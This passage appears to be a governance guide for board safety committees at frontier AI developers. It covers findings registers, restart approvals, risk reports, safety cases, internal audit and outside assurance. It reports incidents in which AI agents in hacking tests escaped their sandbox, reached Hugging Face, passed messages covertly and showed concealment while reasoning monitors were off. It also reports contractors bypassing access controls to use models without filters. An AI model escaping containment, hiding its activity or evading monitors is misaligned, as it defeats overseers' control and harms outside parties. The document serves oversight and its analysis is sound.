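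Directors will mostly see a summary of the findings register, which can easily make progress look better than it is. If management has closed 18 of 20 findings, the closure rate is 90%, but the two still open may concern the sandbox and the system for shutting down a run. The summary should therefore list every overdue item that could lead to serious harm and show how late each one is, counted from its original deadline. It should also give the number of findings that came back after closure. If a tenth of verified closures fail within a year, that suggests problems with the verification as well as the fixes.

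Accepting a risk is sometimes sensible, since a fix may cost more than the harm it prevents or introduce new faults. The register needs the name of the person who accepted the risk, because people are more careful when they sign for something. It also needs an expiry date for each acceptance, or one meant to last a month will become permanent.

A manager can reasonably accept a risk that falls on the company. But Hugging Face never agreed to bear the risk of OpenAI's tests, and no one at OpenAI could agree on Hugging Face's behalf. Where a failed control could hurt outsiders, it makes sense to send the decision to accept that risk to the committee.

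### Deciding to restart

Restarting an activity and closing a finding are separate decisions. A company may reasonably resume an activity before it has corrected every cause, if strong interim protection is in place. It may also close a finding but keep the activity paused because of another problem. On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its tests without the protection or the knowledge that would have made an early restart reasonable.

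The pressure to resume training is considerable. OpenAI wrote in August that its new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". On 26 August it said that its largest planned training run would stay on hold while it validated safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment in smaller runs. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI restarted the run two days later. Much of the work may have been nearly finished by then, but outsiders cannot tell what evidence led OpenAI to restart. The September escape came 23 days after the restart, and public accounts do not establish whether it happened in the same run.

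Before a restart that follows a confirmed breach, a committee could ask for four pieces of evidence:

- a retest that began after the last change to the system, with at least as many agents and as much computing power as the activity itself will use
- monitoring that already runs on the activity, with its coverage stated, since a promise to extend it later protects nobody in the meantime
- a drill in which staff stopped a run of the same kind, with the time it took
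- a list of what is still open, and the name of the person who accepts each remaining risk

The retest will be expensive, and a minor fault would not justify it. The 11 days OpenAI took in September suggest that even a fairly demanding retest need not stop work for a whole quarter.

Nobody whose schedule depends on the activity should approve its restart alone. In a workable arrangement, the research team would propose the restart and an executive responsible for security or safety would approve it. The committee's chair would receive the evidence beforehand and could refuse the restart. OpenAI's committee may already have this power through its right of approval, if resuming tests after an escape counts as a safety and security matter. News accounts of the October restart do not identify who approved it.

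The chair's role in approving a restart could be limited to checking that all four pieces of evidence exist and that the right people signed them, and refusing if anything is missing. This takes no engineering knowledge. It would meet most of a reasonable objection to involving directors at all, which is that they cannot judge whether a network barrier is sound and that a chair who has approved a restart may be reluctant to criticise it afterwards.

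The approval to restart should also be narrow. After the July incident, OpenAI decided to bring back models one workload at a time, under specified restrictions, and kept the hacking test that had caused the incident switched off. Staff can watch a small restart closely and stop it with little disruption. The approval should list the events that would end it automatically, such as any contact with an outside address, so that the people on duty do not have to debate whether to stop.

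## What system cards, risk reports and safety cases tell a director

Frontier developers already publish long documents about the safety of their models. A committee with two or three busy members might reasonably ask whether those would do, or whether management has to write something new for the board. There are four main kinds:

- A safety framework is a company's own set of rules on dangerous capabilities. Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework.
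- A system card is the safety document that a company publishes with a new model.
- A risk report is a periodic assessment of the overall risk from a company's models, including some that it has not released.
- A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting.

A framework only sets out what a company intends to do, so it cannot show whether controls worked, where they failed or what management fixed. It still matters to directors because it determines some of the information they receive.

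### What the frameworks send to directors

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, staff draft a risk report and collect criticism of it from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. After they decide, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report, the decision and the internal criticism.

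So directors normally learn of a decision that management has already made. But the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves when the decision depends heavily on marginal risk, meaning the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a summary by the research organisation GovAI, treats this as a special case. Anthropic also decided in October 2024 against having its board approve tests in advance, because the best tests were changing too often. That is a fair reason, but the decision leaves management to choose the tests as well as judge the results.

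OpenAI has two frameworks. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. The newer Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company complies with Californian and EU law. Not For Private Gain finds the newer one weaker. For example, the Preparedness Framework covers internal use more fully and provides for outside evaluations, while the newer document says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. But the newer one is what OpenAI filed under California's SB 53, which allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. If management reports that it complied with "our framework", directors should ask which framework it means.

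| Company | What directors receive | Who receives it | When | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk report, with the decision and internal criticism | Board and Trust | Every three to six months | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and Trust approve if marginal risk is central |
| Anthropic | Staff reports that the company may have broken the policy, proven or not | Board | Quarterly; promptly if proven and material to safety | Management investigates and corrects |
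| Anthropic | Proposed changes to the policy | Board and Trust | As they arise | Board, after consulting the Trust |
| OpenAI | Material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework | Safety and Security Committee; board of OpenAI Ireland | As they arise | OpenAI's legal staff run the process; both bodies have oversight |
| OpenAI | Major model releases | Safety and Security Committee | At each release | The committee can delay a release |

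The last row comes from OpenAI's (2025) update on voluntary commitments. The row above it lists everything the Frontier Governance Framework expressly sends to the committee. Under it, OpenAI tells the committee when the rules change, but no clause requires it to tell the committee when a control fails. Staff who assess a safety incident notify "appropriate internal teams". If the yearly assessment finds a departure from the EU Code of Practice, OpenAI must write a remediation plan, but no clause requires it to send the committee that plan.

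The committee may well receive much more in practice, because it has broad contractual rights. But a director who relied only on the framework could go a year without seeing a test result.

Anthropic's reporting lines are better for this purpose. The quarterly update on staff reports is especially useful because it includes complaints that management rejected. But the policy names only the board and the Trust, so someone still has to decide how much of this material the two members of the Safety and Risk Committee see, and how early.

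### How the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives each company a percentage on each criterion, 780 scores in all, and supports every score with a quotation and a reason. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk, and governance includes board-level oversight.

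Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice among the twelve companies on each criterion would have scored 54%.

Governance had the widest gap between the median (20%) and the best available practice (75%). Companies could presumably close much of that gap by copying one another, which is harder with, for example, methods for estimating risk. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail.

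All twelve companies also scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, the amount of risk they are willing to accept. This result matters more for directors, because they cannot check a claim from management that residual risk is "acceptable" unless the company has defined what that means.

The percentages call for some caution. The study comes from SaferAI and scores companies against the risk framework that Campos and colleagues published earlier in 2025. Siméon Campos, Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos worked on both. A company that managed risk well in some other way could score badly. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment appears in the text, which may differ from what the company does.

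Some of the scores are also out of date. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July. According to its change log, the April revision gave the Trust regular briefings and the power to request an outside review of a risk report, which would probably raise Anthropic's governance score. The February rewrite probably has the opposite effect, because it dropped Anthropic's earlier commitment to bring its models' risk down to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did.

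OpenAI did not change its Preparedness Framework between April 2025 and September 2026, although the framework calls for a review at least once a year. Not For Private Gain points out that the framework specifies no safeguards for models at the Critical level, because OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level. When OpenAI later placed Astra at the Critical level for hacking, directors had no published standard for judging Astra's safeguards.

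### Models without a system card

Directors are more likely to have read a system card than any of the other documents. A good one answers part of the first question, because it reports tests of the safeguards on the version of the model that customers will get. But a card describes one model around the time of its release, while a committee needs to know how controls performed over a period in which the company used many models, some only internally.

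The break-in at Hugging Face shows how much a director can miss because of that gap. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the intrusion, so it had no reason to write a system card for it. A director could have read every card OpenAI published before July 2026 without learning that the company was running this model in hacking tests with its reasoning monitors off. The failures were in the test environment, which could also have let out a different model, so better cards would not have solved the problem.

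The Frontier Governance Framework also provides for a model report, which records how OpenAI assessed and reduced a model's risks. Every six months OpenAI decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip the update if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU Code. A serious incident can also lead to an update. But a monitor could stop running on an unchanged model for months without leading to an update, unless somebody noticed and judged that the failure undermined the case for the model's safety.

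A smaller risk is that a report's summary may not match its body. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) gave the alignment risk as "low" in the executive summary and "very low" in the body. It corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June. Seven weeks later, in its August risk report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". A director who read only the summaries would have seen the rating change twice, but only the second change reflected a new judgement about risk.

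### What two risk reports revealed

Risk reports come much closer to what a committee needs. Anthropic's must cover every model it has released, plus internal models whose risks significantly exceed those in earlier reports. They must discuss how effective the safeguards are. They must also list noteworthy cases in which practice departed, even temporarily, from what the previous report described, which gives the committee something close to a list of findings.

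The August 2026 report, for example, covers Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic has no plans to release it and has not run the full set of pre-release tests on it. A director who relied on system cards might not know it existed.

The reports have a mixed record on whether controls worked. Anthropic published the first, which is over 100 pages long, in February 2026 and presented it as an evaluation of catastrophic risk in light of its models' abilities and its safeguards. At that time, one of the most important safeguards was not running on a large body of traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the gap, using the August report.

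Anthropic uses filters called classifiers to block its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with a model. Vendors had vetted these people, but often without any screening that could have stopped someone who wanted a weapon.

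Anthropic now writes that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It has raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low".

The gap arose because a setting meant only for internal use switched off both the blocking and the logging. Coverage calculated from the classifiers' own logs could have come out at 100%, because those logs contained only traffic that the classifiers had seen. A coverage figure therefore needs a traffic total from records that the control does not produce. In this case, Anthropic had the raw transcripts and could go back to them later.

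Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors and other users had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attack exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is only partly reassuring, because it depends on what share of such conversations Sonnet 5 caught, and The Next Web mentions no check of the transcripts that the model left unflagged.

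The report also covers a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors used a flaw to obtain an access key and ran models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them the contractors could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip, contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. The quick response is therefore better evidence of how staff handle a known problem than of Anthropic's ability to detect one.

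Anthropic concluded that similar problems it does not know about are now more likely. Directors should probably give that conclusion more weight than the one-word rating, and ask where management has looked for those problems. An outside review would not necessarily have helped in February. METR (2026) reviewed that report's section on automated research, which is a different subject.

### Ratings and moving thresholds

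A risk rating can change while the evidence stays much the same. Anthropic wrote that its arguments on misalignment "likely still support" the old rating of "very low", and that it raised the rating because recent incidents had made the company less certain. That seems sensible, but a reader may think the higher rating reflects a measured increase in risk.

Anthropic also asked an instance of Mythos 5, with access to internal messages, documents and code, to check the draft for omissions. After a 24-minute review, the model wrote that the decision to raise the rating had been "genuinely contested inside the company". It also found that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, these two points would have been worth addressing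 in more detail. Anthropic also left out of the public version an entire incident that Mythos 5 described as among the most informative about alignment.

Under the policy, Anthropic's board receives internal feedback with each report, so directors should have access to the disagreement. They could ask the people on each side what evidence would change their minds. The repeated failure of the data mechanism also belongs in a remediation register, with an owner and a deadline, whether or not the report is revised.

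Ratings are harder to compare when the threshold changes. Until May 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August the company reported that its models may give such attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. A director who read only that no model had crossed the threshold would not know that one might have crossed the old threshold. The new wording may well describe the danger better, and the policy requires the board to approve such changes. Even so, management should give the result under both versions in at least one report after a change.

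### The argument in a safety case

Stelling and colleagues explain that safety cases for frontier models usually include one or more of three arguments: that the model cannot do the harm (inability), that safeguards would prevent it (control), and that the model is unlikely to attempt it (alignment). A committee that oversees controls will mostly be interested in the control argument.

Suppose OpenAI had required a written safety case before it restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The control argument would have needed at least these claims:

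- Agents cannot use the package store to reach the internet.
- Agents cannot pass messages to one another.
- If they manage to do either, a monitor will flag it and staff will stop the run in time.

The only published evidence for the first claim is the three failed attempts of 6 July. The second claim was false because agents had another copy of the package store. Nobody could honestly have made the third while the reasoning monitors were off. A director can see that an argument is missing a step without understanding package stores.

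Anthropic has moved towards this kind of document. Its earlier rules required an "affirmative case" about misalignment once a model crossed a research threshold. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said it was increasingly hard to be sure, and published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Its current policy recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety at each level of capability, instead of a fixed list of safeguards. Anthropic admits that companies may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument.

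OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework requires the company to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. Directors should ask for the list of conditions. If one is that monitors can no longer read the model's reasoning, the committee can ask at every meeting whether they still can. A weaker test result would then reopen the decision to accept the risks, without anyone having to wait for an incident.

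The main weakness of a safety case is that the people who write it usually want the project to go ahead. They start from the conclusion that the system is safe and collect support for it, so a well-written case may reflect their writing skill more than the system's safety. A committee could reduce this problem by asking a second team to write the strongest case against that conclusion.

Anthropic's reliance on AI models to assess risk is another weakness, and it will probably grow. The company already used Claude models to search the contractors' transcripts and review the draft report. In its policy, it anticipates a time when AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment and may be able to manipulate the evidence. Directors should know which evidence came from a model and what a person did to check it.

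### Using a risk report as the board report

There is a good argument for giving directors the risk report instead of having management write a separate paper. Two accounts of the same controls can become inconsistent, and the private one may be less critical. Anthropic must share each full report with at least 200 employees, some of whom will know if a claim about a safeguard is wrong. It also publicly disclosed the contractor gap, the kind of problem few managers would volunteer in a board paper.

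The August report could serve as most of a board report. The biggest obstacle to using it as the whole report is timing. Anthropic may set a report's cutoff date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report can follow six months later, so a failure the day after the cutoff could take about seven months to appear in a report. The August report covers the period to 15 July. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, remarks that even this one-month lag now seems long. If Anthropic takes the full six months before its next report, a committee that meets on 31 January 2027, the White House's target date, will be working from evidence that is 200 days old.

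Management also decides which departures from earlier practice are "noteworthy" enough to include. Even if it chooses honestly, it may leave out a minor fault that looks to a director like the third of its kind.

A risk report could do the job with a short supplement for each committee meeting. The supplement would need to add:

- the coverage of each important control across the whole period, with the total taken from independent records
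- every open finding, however minor, and the state of its correction
- any assumption in the report, or in a safety case, that has stopped being true since the last meeting
- the decisions that management wants from the directors, including any risk it wants them to accept

The first item would have been the most valuable in February 2026. If staff had compared the classifiers' logs with the raw transcripts, they would have found the contractor traffic. Directors could then have asked why the filters were off, and they could have done so about two months before Anthropic closed the gap.

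## Who checks what management reports

Comparing the classifiers' logs with the raw transcripts would have required little skill, but it needed someone whose job was to doubt the coverage figure. The people who run a control rarely have that job. They usually believe in the control, often choose the figure, and would have to explain any gap.

Management's reports on its own controls can mislead a committee even when everyone is honest. As an invented example, suppose directors think there is a 70% chance that a monitor works. The staff who run it would call it effective 95% of the time if it worked and 80% of the time if it didn't, because they rarely look where it isn't running. If they report that it is effective, the directors should raise their estimate only to about 73% (0.665/0.905). If the same report came from an independent tester who would also pass a working monitor 95% of the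 time but a broken one only 20% of the time, they should raise it to about 92% (0.665/0.725). How much directors learn from good news always depends on how likely the same person was to report bad news, and better slides don't change that likelihood.

### The Three Lines Model

Many companies divide the work of managing and checking risk according to the Three Lines Model, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains the model and why AI companies should adopt its last line. At a frontier developer, the lines would look roughly like this:

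- The first line does the work and runs the controls. It includes the researchers who launch hacking tests and the engineers who operate the monitors.
- The second line sets standards, advises the first line and challenges it. A safety or risk team might rule that no test with tools may run unmonitored, and refuse requests for exceptions.
- The third line is internal audit. Its staff take no part in the work, test what the other two lines report, and answer to the board, usually through its audit committee.

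The second line is still part of management, so its reports are not independent in the sense a committee needs. According to Schuett, the chief risk officer reports on the level of risk, and the head of internal audit (the chief audit executive) tells the board how far to trust that report. Outside auditors and regulators provide further checks.

### Internal challenge at OpenAI

Second-line staff can object from inside the company before a test starts. In August 2026, a dispute arose over whether OpenAI had weakened its second line. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm and designed ways to contain them. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* reported that responsibility for areas such as biological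 and cyber risk passed to senior staff in separate teams, and that OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of its planned share sale.

OpenAI denies disbanding the team. A spokesperson said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes, however, that nobody disputes that OpenAI assigned the subjects to senior staff within existing teams.

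There is a decent argument for that arrangement, because specialists who sit with the engineers may notice more, and colleagues can file warnings with a central risk team and then forget them. But the July failures involved hacking tests, a shared software store and the training of a model, so a specialist in any one subject could easily have seen only part of them.

Whether safety staff depend on the people they object to matters more to a committee than what their team is called. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI had merged safety and research under a new vice-president in July, as Jain's predecessor left. If Jain reports to that vice-president, one executive can settle an argument between safety and the research schedule without any director hearing of it. Directors could ask whom she reports to and how often her staff objected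 to a run or a release in the past quarter. If they never objected, that would be worrying at a company this busy. OpenAI slowed its next model in August, so evidently somebody there could still say no, but The Next Web points out that the company has not said who made that decision.

### The argument for internal audit

Schuett's case that frontier developers need a third line has five steps:

1. Directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they think the board wants to hear.
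2. The risks of frontier AI are hard to assess. Many have no precedent, and the methods are much less sophisticated than those in aviation or nuclear power, so some of them are probably flawed.
3. The people best placed to find the flaws have reasons not to. Developers often test their own models, and a finding that safeguards are inadequate could oblige the company to pause at great cost.
4. Some flaws will therefore stay hidden unless somebody looks for them deliberately.
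5. Internal auditors can do this because they work inside the company but do not answer to the executives they examine.

The events of 2026 support the first four steps fairly well. OpenAI's hacking tests were not monitored, and Anthropic's contractor traffic was not filtered. Someone in the right role might have found both gaps by asking what the controls did not cover.

The fifth step is weaker. Schuett cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but well-run companies may be more willing to pay for good auditors. Boeing had an internal audit group, but its job did not include aeroplane safety.

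Schuett suggests some useful tasks for the auditors. They could examine how a developer decides which tests to run, since the most serious omission may be a test nobody thought of. They could use early test results to predict later ones, which would show how far the results generalise. They could also attend the meetings where staff interpret results, and interview staff to find out whether they follow the company's safety framework in substance or only complete the required formalities.

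He also concedes three limits. Auditors cause friction, and staff may resist people who look for flaws in their work. Executives may informally capture the auditors, even if the organisation chart shows them as independent. The benefits also depend on the individual auditors, and few candidates know both AI and internal audit.

Schuett responds to the concern about friction by arguing that delay can be in the developer's own interest. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The argument works well for embarrassing failures but is less convincing for harms that fall on outsiders. A committee can do more about capture. If the directors appoint the chief audit executive, set the pay and must approve any dismissal, management has fewer ways to reward or threaten that person.

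### Which developers have one

When Schuett last revised his paper, in 2024, no frontier developer appeared to have an internal audit function. He relied on public information and acknowledged that companies might have one without disclosing it or might call it something else. The framework scores from Stelling and colleagues suggest that little had changed on paper by the end of 2025.

Most listed companies have adopted the Three Lines Model, according to Schuett, so Google, Meta and Nvidia may well have internal auditors. It is harder to know whether those auditors examine model safety or only finances and ordinary computer systems. Anthropic has an Alignment Stress-Testing Team, whose mandate is to show how the company's alignment strategy could fail. Schuett mentions the team as an example of the technical testing that auditors might do, but does not call it internal audit.

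The Accord's internal team, due by 31 December 2026, could become a third line at all six companies, because checking that controls operate as intended is an auditor's task. But if the team reports to the executive who runs the controls, it belongs to the second line, whatever the company calls it. A committee can find out which it is at its first meeting by asking who can hire and fire the head of the team.

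### Four choices in setting one up

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) works through the practical decisions. Each has a drawback a committee should know about before approving an audit plan.

An audit's scope can be the model itself, the systems around it, or the governance that decides how the company uses it. Tests of a model give the most direct evidence of danger but go out of date fastest, because attackers keep finding new methods. They also need scarce specialists and can hold up a release. Audits of systems, such as monitors and access controls, stay valid for longer and use skills that ordinary IT auditors have, but they cannot show how dangerous the model is. Governance audits are the cheapest and stay valid the longest, but they are also the easiest to pass while something is badly wrong. Before its 2017 data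 breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents, but it had not patched vulnerabilities it knew about. A committee mainly concerned with controls should probably start with systems. A system audit in June 2026 could have found that OpenAI's hacking tests had no reasoning monitor, which no test of the model would have revealed.

Access to information largely determines what an auditor can conclude. An auditor can judge whether a control is well designed from policies and system documents alone, but to show that it worked, they need incident records, interviews and, for most AI controls, technical material such as logs. Technical material is also the most dangerous to leak, particularly the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Companies can reduce this risk by using secure rooms and timed, monitored sessions. Apollo Research,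 which tests models for deceptive behaviour, read the internal reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini under limits on time and volume. If a company still refuses access, Gomez and colleagues want the auditors to offer only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

Staffing involves a similar trade-off between security and credibility. Employees can see sensitive material without it leaving the company, and they learn how the company works in practice. But outsiders may doubt that a company can assess itself impartially, and an engineer who moves into audit may have to check a control they built. An outside firm can start sooner and looks more independent, but it knows the systems less well and may want to sell the company advice. Gomez and colleagues favour keeping the chief audit executive in-house and letting them bring in outside specialists. The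 choice need not be permanent. The British bank Monzo moved from a fully outsourced audit function in 2018 to a largely in-house one by 2024.

The last choice is how often to audit. High-risk areas usually get a full audit once a year, but Gomez and colleagues estimate that major model releases are roughly 110 days apart, so about three would fall between audits. Quarterly audits would provide more current information but take engineers away from safety work. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, which is still slow for this industry. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests the day after its July repair and resumed training 11 days after its September escape, so a rapid review ordered at the time would have finished too late to inform either decision. Automated checks that run continuously could keep up, although somebody would then have to audit the automation. It seems sensible to automate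 checks of simple facts, such as whether a monitor is on, and use slower audits to assess how well the monitor works.

### What outsiders examine

Internal auditors are still employees, so the Accord also asks for an outsider. That could mean several quite different services.

| Check | What it examines | Access | Who pays | Who gets the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of a model | What the model can do or tends to do | The model for a limited time, sometimes with its reasoning | Often the developer; METR's policy is to take no fee | The developer, and the public if a report follows |
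| Audit of a control | Whether a safeguard was well designed and ran throughout a period | Logs, documents, staff and the control itself | The developer, as client | The developer, and any customers or regulators it shows |
| Investigation after an incident | What happened and why | Transcripts, records and interviews about one event | Varies; METR and Redwood took no fee from OpenAI | In that case OpenAI, then the public |
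| Embedded evaluation | Potentially any of these, while the work is going on | Set by agreement | Set by agreement | Set by agreement |

Developers have mostly bought assessments of how much harm a model could do. These help directors decide how strong the controls must be, but provide little evidence of whether the controls worked. Rein and Kaufman's attack on OpenAI's monitoring came closer to an audit because it estimated coverage, though only for one control up to one date.

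None of these services automatically delivers its results to the board. To fix that, the committee itself can approve the contract, as a listed company's audit committee does with its financial auditor, and require the outsider to send its full report to the chair and management at the same time.

### The METR and Redwood investigation as assurance

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident is a good test of the value of outside assurance because the investigators were unusually open about its terms. On 29 July, Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether the hacking test itself contributed.

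The parties agreed that the report would not assess the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the breach, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. Those are close to the three things a committee most needs to know. A director would be wrong to cite the report as independent confirmation that OpenAI had fixed its controls.

The investigators did better on access, partly because they asked for more. They planned two days at OpenAI's offices and spent six, over three visits. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted in a draft that this evidence was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. They then picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded from this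 that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Directors should expect the same kind of check whenever management selects the evidence, since a sample chosen by the company may leave out what it failed to notice.

METR had separately set out the access a thorough investigation would need, which The Decoder summarised. The investigators got some of it:

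- They could not run the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either.
- They had transcripts, unredacted according to OpenAI, for the vast majority of the agents on the main message board. Most of these lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and some appeared to end early.
- They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.
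- They did not search the training data, because how the behaviour arose in training was out of scope.

The terms also limited what the public could read. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, although the investigators state that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it. OpenAI allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning in the public report. The private version contained more than 100, so the Safety and Security Committee should read that one.

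*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) described METR and Redwood as independent research firms, which is fair with regard to fees. But they used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol read transcripts too long for people to get through. The investigators therefore relied heavily on a model built by the company they were investigating, and other copies of that model had taken part in the incident. The investigators warn that these AI assistants were often unreliable and that they themselves probably did not catch every error.

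An evaluator that takes no fees from AI companies can still depend on them for future access. Wijk and colleagues write that METR's work relies on good relationships with AI companies, and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future. This influenced some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

### Evaluators inside the company

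Embedding outside evaluators in the company could ease some of these problems. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The deadlines the White House set in December are for an external auditor, and an embedded evaluator may or may not count as one.

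An embedded evaluator might see an odd event while staff were still trying to understand it, and would not have to reconstruct an incident from files weeks later. But evaluators may come to think like their hosts, or soften their findings to keep their access. Much depends on whether they can choose what to examine, whether they can call the committee's chair without permission, and who can end the arrangement. It would be safer if only the committee could end it. Staff also need to feel free to talk to evaluators. That may be harder at OpenAI now that it has dismissed the researcher who had been METR's technical contact, whatever the reason for the dismissal.

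### Who counts as independent

The Accord requires an outside auditor or evaluator, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece in Fortune, criticises it for not specifying who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, or agree a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks, and still publish a favourable report.

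Avani Desai is right about the gap, although she runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from stricter rules. She wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review, which is mostly ordinary practice in other kinds of audit. Her commercial interest matters most in her call for minimum qualifications, with accreditation where appropriate. METR describes itself as a research organisation, not an auditor, and a badly written rule could exclude the people who know most about how models misbehave. Desai accepts that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess everything.

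The developers may write the rules themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to a report by The Information. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays that report without verifying it. As of late September 2026, the companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of the year or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The authority would be modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

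FINRA works under a federal regulator, but the new body would have no government oversight. The companies had wanted some, but the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The new body's enforcement powers were also unsettled. Certification could still help, since even a modest common standard would stop a company from simply hiring the least demanding auditor. But the companies would be certifying their own auditors through a body they had set up, and an auditor who lost certification after a harsh report would have reason to suspect that the report was the cause.

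Companies had to hire auditors for the first round by 31 December 2026, quite possibly before the Authority existed, so committees will have to apply their own test to those auditors. It would be enough to require that the auditor did not design or operate the control, discloses all income and free services from the developer, and can report to directors without management's approval.

### What an assurance report should contain

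Whoever does the work, the committee needs enough detail to see how much weight the conclusion can bear:

- Scope: the controls, activities and dates that the assessor examined, and who chose them.
- Exclusions: what the assessor left out, and at whose request. For the August investigation, this entry would have begun with the effectiveness of safeguards.
- Access refused: every request for data, systems or staff that the company turned down or narrowed, with its reason. If there were none, the report should say so.
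- Tests: what the assessor did personally, what an AI model did, and what rests on management's word. The sample sizes and the failures belong here.
- Conclusion: a separate verdict for each control, with the level of assurance. Reasonable assurance means that the assessor had enough evidence to conclude that the control worked. Limited assurance means roughly that the assessor found no sign of failure after less searching. Sometimes the honest verdict is that the evidence supports no conclusion.

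The report should also record any changes management requested to the draft, and whether the assessor accepted them. Correcting a date is harmless, but directors would want to know if "did not operate" had become "operated with exceptions".

With an internal team, an outside auditor and perhaps embedded evaluators, directors may get too many of these reports. Schuett calls the result "assurance fatigue" and recommends that the assessors coordinate their work and combine their reports where appropriate. Coordinating coverage is sensible because it exposes controls that nobody has tested, but combining conclusions is riskier. If internal audit thinks a monitor works and the outside auditor does not, an agreed paragraph could hide a disagreement the committee needs to know about, so each assessor should give a separate verdict.

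At every meeting, the committee should see the chief audit executive and the outside assessor separately, with no other executives in the room, because some things will never appear in writing. If private sessions are called only when something seems wrong, they look like accusations, and managers will notice who asked for them. Directors could ask which finding was hardest to get into the report, what the assessor would have tested with another month, and whether anyone seemed afraid to answer questions. If the assessor has nothing to add, the session can end after five minutes.

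## How to put the committee's report together

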